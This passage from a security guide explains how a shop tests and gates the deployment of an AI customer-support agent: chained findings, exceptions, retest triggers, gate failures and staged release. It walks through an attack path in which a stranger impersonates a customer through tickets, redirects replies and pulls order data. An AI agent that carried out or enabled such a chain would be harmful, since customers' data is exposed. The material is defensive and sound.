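**Two Medium findings that are Critical together.** Suppose the retest finds two more faults. The first is that the ticket form doesn't verify the customer's email address, so a stranger can open a ticket in customer B's name. This is Medium because the stranger gains nothing, as replies go to B's real address and refunds to B's card, but the shop could lose up to its daily limit in unwanted refunds. The second is that the form lets a customer change the reply address while a ticket is open. This is also Medium, because someone who briefly gets into one customer's open ticket could redirect that customer's order details.

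Together, the faults let a stranger open a ticket as B, change the reply address and ask for B's latest order. The order API's check passes because the token correctly identifies B as the customer on the ticket, and the email service accepts the new address because it is now the address on the ticket. The path is rated Critical because a stranger with a list of email addresses stolen from another website can repeat this for up to 2,000 customers a day, the agent's lookup limit.

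CVSS would score the separate faults at about 6.9 and 5.3, and the whole path at 8.7. A deployment gate based only on individual ratings would let the agent through. The tester should therefore list what each open finding gives an attacker and what it requires, check whether one finding provides what another requires, and rate any complete path as a separate finding. Here, the shop can break the path by emailing a confirmation link to the original address and issuing no token until the customer clicks it. The tester then has to retest the whole path.

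### Exceptions

Sometimes a fix can't be ready in time. Suppose the order system won't accept tokens that name the customer until an upgrade in January. The order API fault would stay Critical, and the shop's rules allow no exceptions for Critical findings.

The engineers add two compensating controls, which are temporary measures that limit the harm in another way. The harness withholds any record that doesn't belong to the customer on the ticket, and the order API accepts the key only from the credential broker's network address. An attacker now has to break into the broker first, so the rating drops to High. The security reviewer could then sign an exception like this one:

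| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The order API doesn't check which customer a request is for |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Start and expiry | Monday 7 December to Monday 21 December |
| Compensating controls | The harness filter and the address restriction, both tested |
| Harm still possible | Up to 28,000 records in 14 days, at 2,000 a day, after a break-in at the broker |
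| Signer | The security reviewer, who doesn't report to the delivery team |

The exception should state how much harm is still possible, because a signer who sees that 28,000 records are at risk may ask for a lower daily limit before signing. The signer has to be outside the delivery team, because people who would miss a deadline have a strong reason to consider a risk acceptable.

An exception's expiry date should be part of the signed approval, so that the launch system enforces it. An exception recorded only in a spreadsheet can lapse without anyone noticing. The owner should get a warning a week before it expires, and the expiry date should fall on a working day, when someone can respond if the agent stops. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent expansions of an agent's authority.

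### Changes that reopen the gate

An approval covers only what the tester tested. OWASP calls for a new assessment after material changes to an agent's architecture, after new attack techniques appear, and at scheduled intervals. OpenAI's list of reasons to reassess also includes changes in the agent's autonomy and in the environment where it runs. The shop can decide in advance which tests to repeat.

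| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New tool, or new actions in an existing one | Argument limits, combinations with every other tool, and attacks through tickets |
| New model, or a new rule for routing requests between models | All attacks through the model, and a set of ordinary tickets |
| Wider credential scope | Access to other customers' records, audience, expiry and revocation |
| New address, tool or permission in the configuration | Signature tests and the tests for the affected service |
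| New wording in the instructions | Signature check, ordinary tickets and a short set of attacks |
| New harness version or sandbox | The full set |
| New source of text, such as attachments | Attacks through that source |
| An incident, or a published attack on a similar agent | The attack itself, and every path that shares its weak point |

Suppliers can change the system without telling the shop. A tool may gain new actions in an update, and a model supplier may replace the model behind a familiar name. The shop can reduce the risk of an unnoticed model change by requesting a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and by comparing the model named in each response with the approved one.

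Approvals should expire, perhaps after six months, even if nothing seems to have changed. Attackers will have improved in that time, and small changes that seemed harmless separately may together have created a risk.

### How gates fail

Most deployment gates fail because of ordinary workplace pressure. Little data exists on how often each failure happens, so the remedies below rest mostly on reasoning.

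**People argue severities down, and CVSS makes this easy.** Its threat metrics lower a score when nobody has published an exploit or reported an attack. That makes sense for widely used software, but nobody publishes exploits for one shop's private API. An engineer could truthfully mark the order API flaw "unreported" and cut its score from 8.7 to 6.6, which is Medium. Treating a free customer account as a privilege would instead cut the original score to 7.1, although FIRST's rules generally don't count accounts that anyone can create. The shop can prevent much of this by deciding releases on its own scale and by having the tester rate the finding's severity and the owner separately decide whether the business accepts it.

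Exceptions can also become permanent. A team that renews a 14-day exception 26 times has run the agent with a known fault for a year. The shop could allow the original signer to approve one renewal and require the company's director to sign any further ones. At each renewal, the team should report what it has done about the fault since the last one.

If a scanner stops the release every week over a harmless line of code, engineers will begin dismissing its reports unread. The team should record which rules cause false alarms, then correct or remove the worst ones. It can also plant a harmless known fault once a month and see whether anyone stops it. If the fault gets through, the reviewers are probably no longer checking.

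**Teams skip tests for small changes.** A one-line edit to the order API's address looks minor next to a new version of the harness, but it could send the key to a stranger. The pipeline should choose tests from the table above based on which file or setting changed, so that nobody has to judge whether an edit is small. The short set has to be fast, perhaps ten minutes, or people will look for ways around it.

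OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push users toward alternatives with less oversight, though it gives no figures. For example, if approval for an agent takes six weeks, a support manager may paste customers' complaints into a personal chatbot account instead. In that case, blocking deployment has increased the risk. OpenAI recommends telling people what evidence would justify an exception.

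The shop can also make unapproved agents less useful by keeping a register of agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise. This protects the order API, but it can't stop an employee from copying text out of a ticket by hand. A quick approval route for low-risk uses would do more to prevent that.

### Blocking or releasing in stages

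A company can hold an agent back until it passes every test, or release it early with little access and add more as it proves reliable. The six agencies recommend phased deployment, in which the agent's access and autonomy increase over time and are reduced after failures.

The argument for staged release is strong because tests can't reproduce everything real customers write. A month of real tickets may reveal misunderstandings that no tester thought of, and tight limits keep the damage from the resulting mistakes small. Long delays also have drawbacks, since people keep doing the work by hand or turn to unapproved agents.

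The stages have to limit what the agent can do. A common alternative is to send it only a small share of the work, which protects against ordinary mistakes but does little against an attacker. If the shop sends 5% of tickets to the agent at random, someone who files 60 tickets has about a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Without a refund cap, one of those tickets could cost $250,000.

The shop could use three stages:

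| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the current customer's orders and draft replies; staff send them and issue refunds | 1,000 tickets with no other customer's data in a draft |
| 2 | Email the verified address and refund up to $20 each, $200 a day in total | 3,000 tickets with no refund that breaks the shop's policy, and a successful stop drill |
| 3 | Refund up to $100 each, $3,000 a day in total, with approval for more | A new full test every six months |

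If 3,000 ordinary tickets produce no wrong refund, the rate of such mistakes is probably below 0.1%. But this is weak evidence about attacks, because the tickets may not have included any. The shop therefore has to repeat the attack tests before each stage, with the new limits in place. Moving to a new stage also changes the agent's permissions, so the agent has to pass the deployment gate again.

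Strict blocking suits the shop's four original faults because a few direct requests can confirm each one, ordinary engineering can fix it, and an early release would teach the shop nothing about it. A staged release suits the questions that remain once the fixes work, such as how the model handles unusual complaints. Even the first stage needs a working customer check in the order API, because the agent reads customer data from the first day.

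### What is required and what is voluntary

As of late 2026, most of this is voluntary. The six agencies recommend phased release, lists of approved tools, and defaults that make an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, but their guidance is not law. CVSS and AIVSS are not binding by themselves, and OpenAI's guide is company advice. OWASP aligns its scoring with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. A customer's contract or an insurance policy can make any of these mandatory, so the shop should check both.

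General laws apply to agents too. If the shop handles the personal data of people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires security measures appropriate to the risk and regular testing of how well they work. Dated test results, signed approvals and closed findings would help the shop show that it complied, although the regulation doesn't prescribe a scoring system or a release gate. The EU's AI Act will add cybersecurity duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but an ordinary shop's support agent probably isn't one of them.
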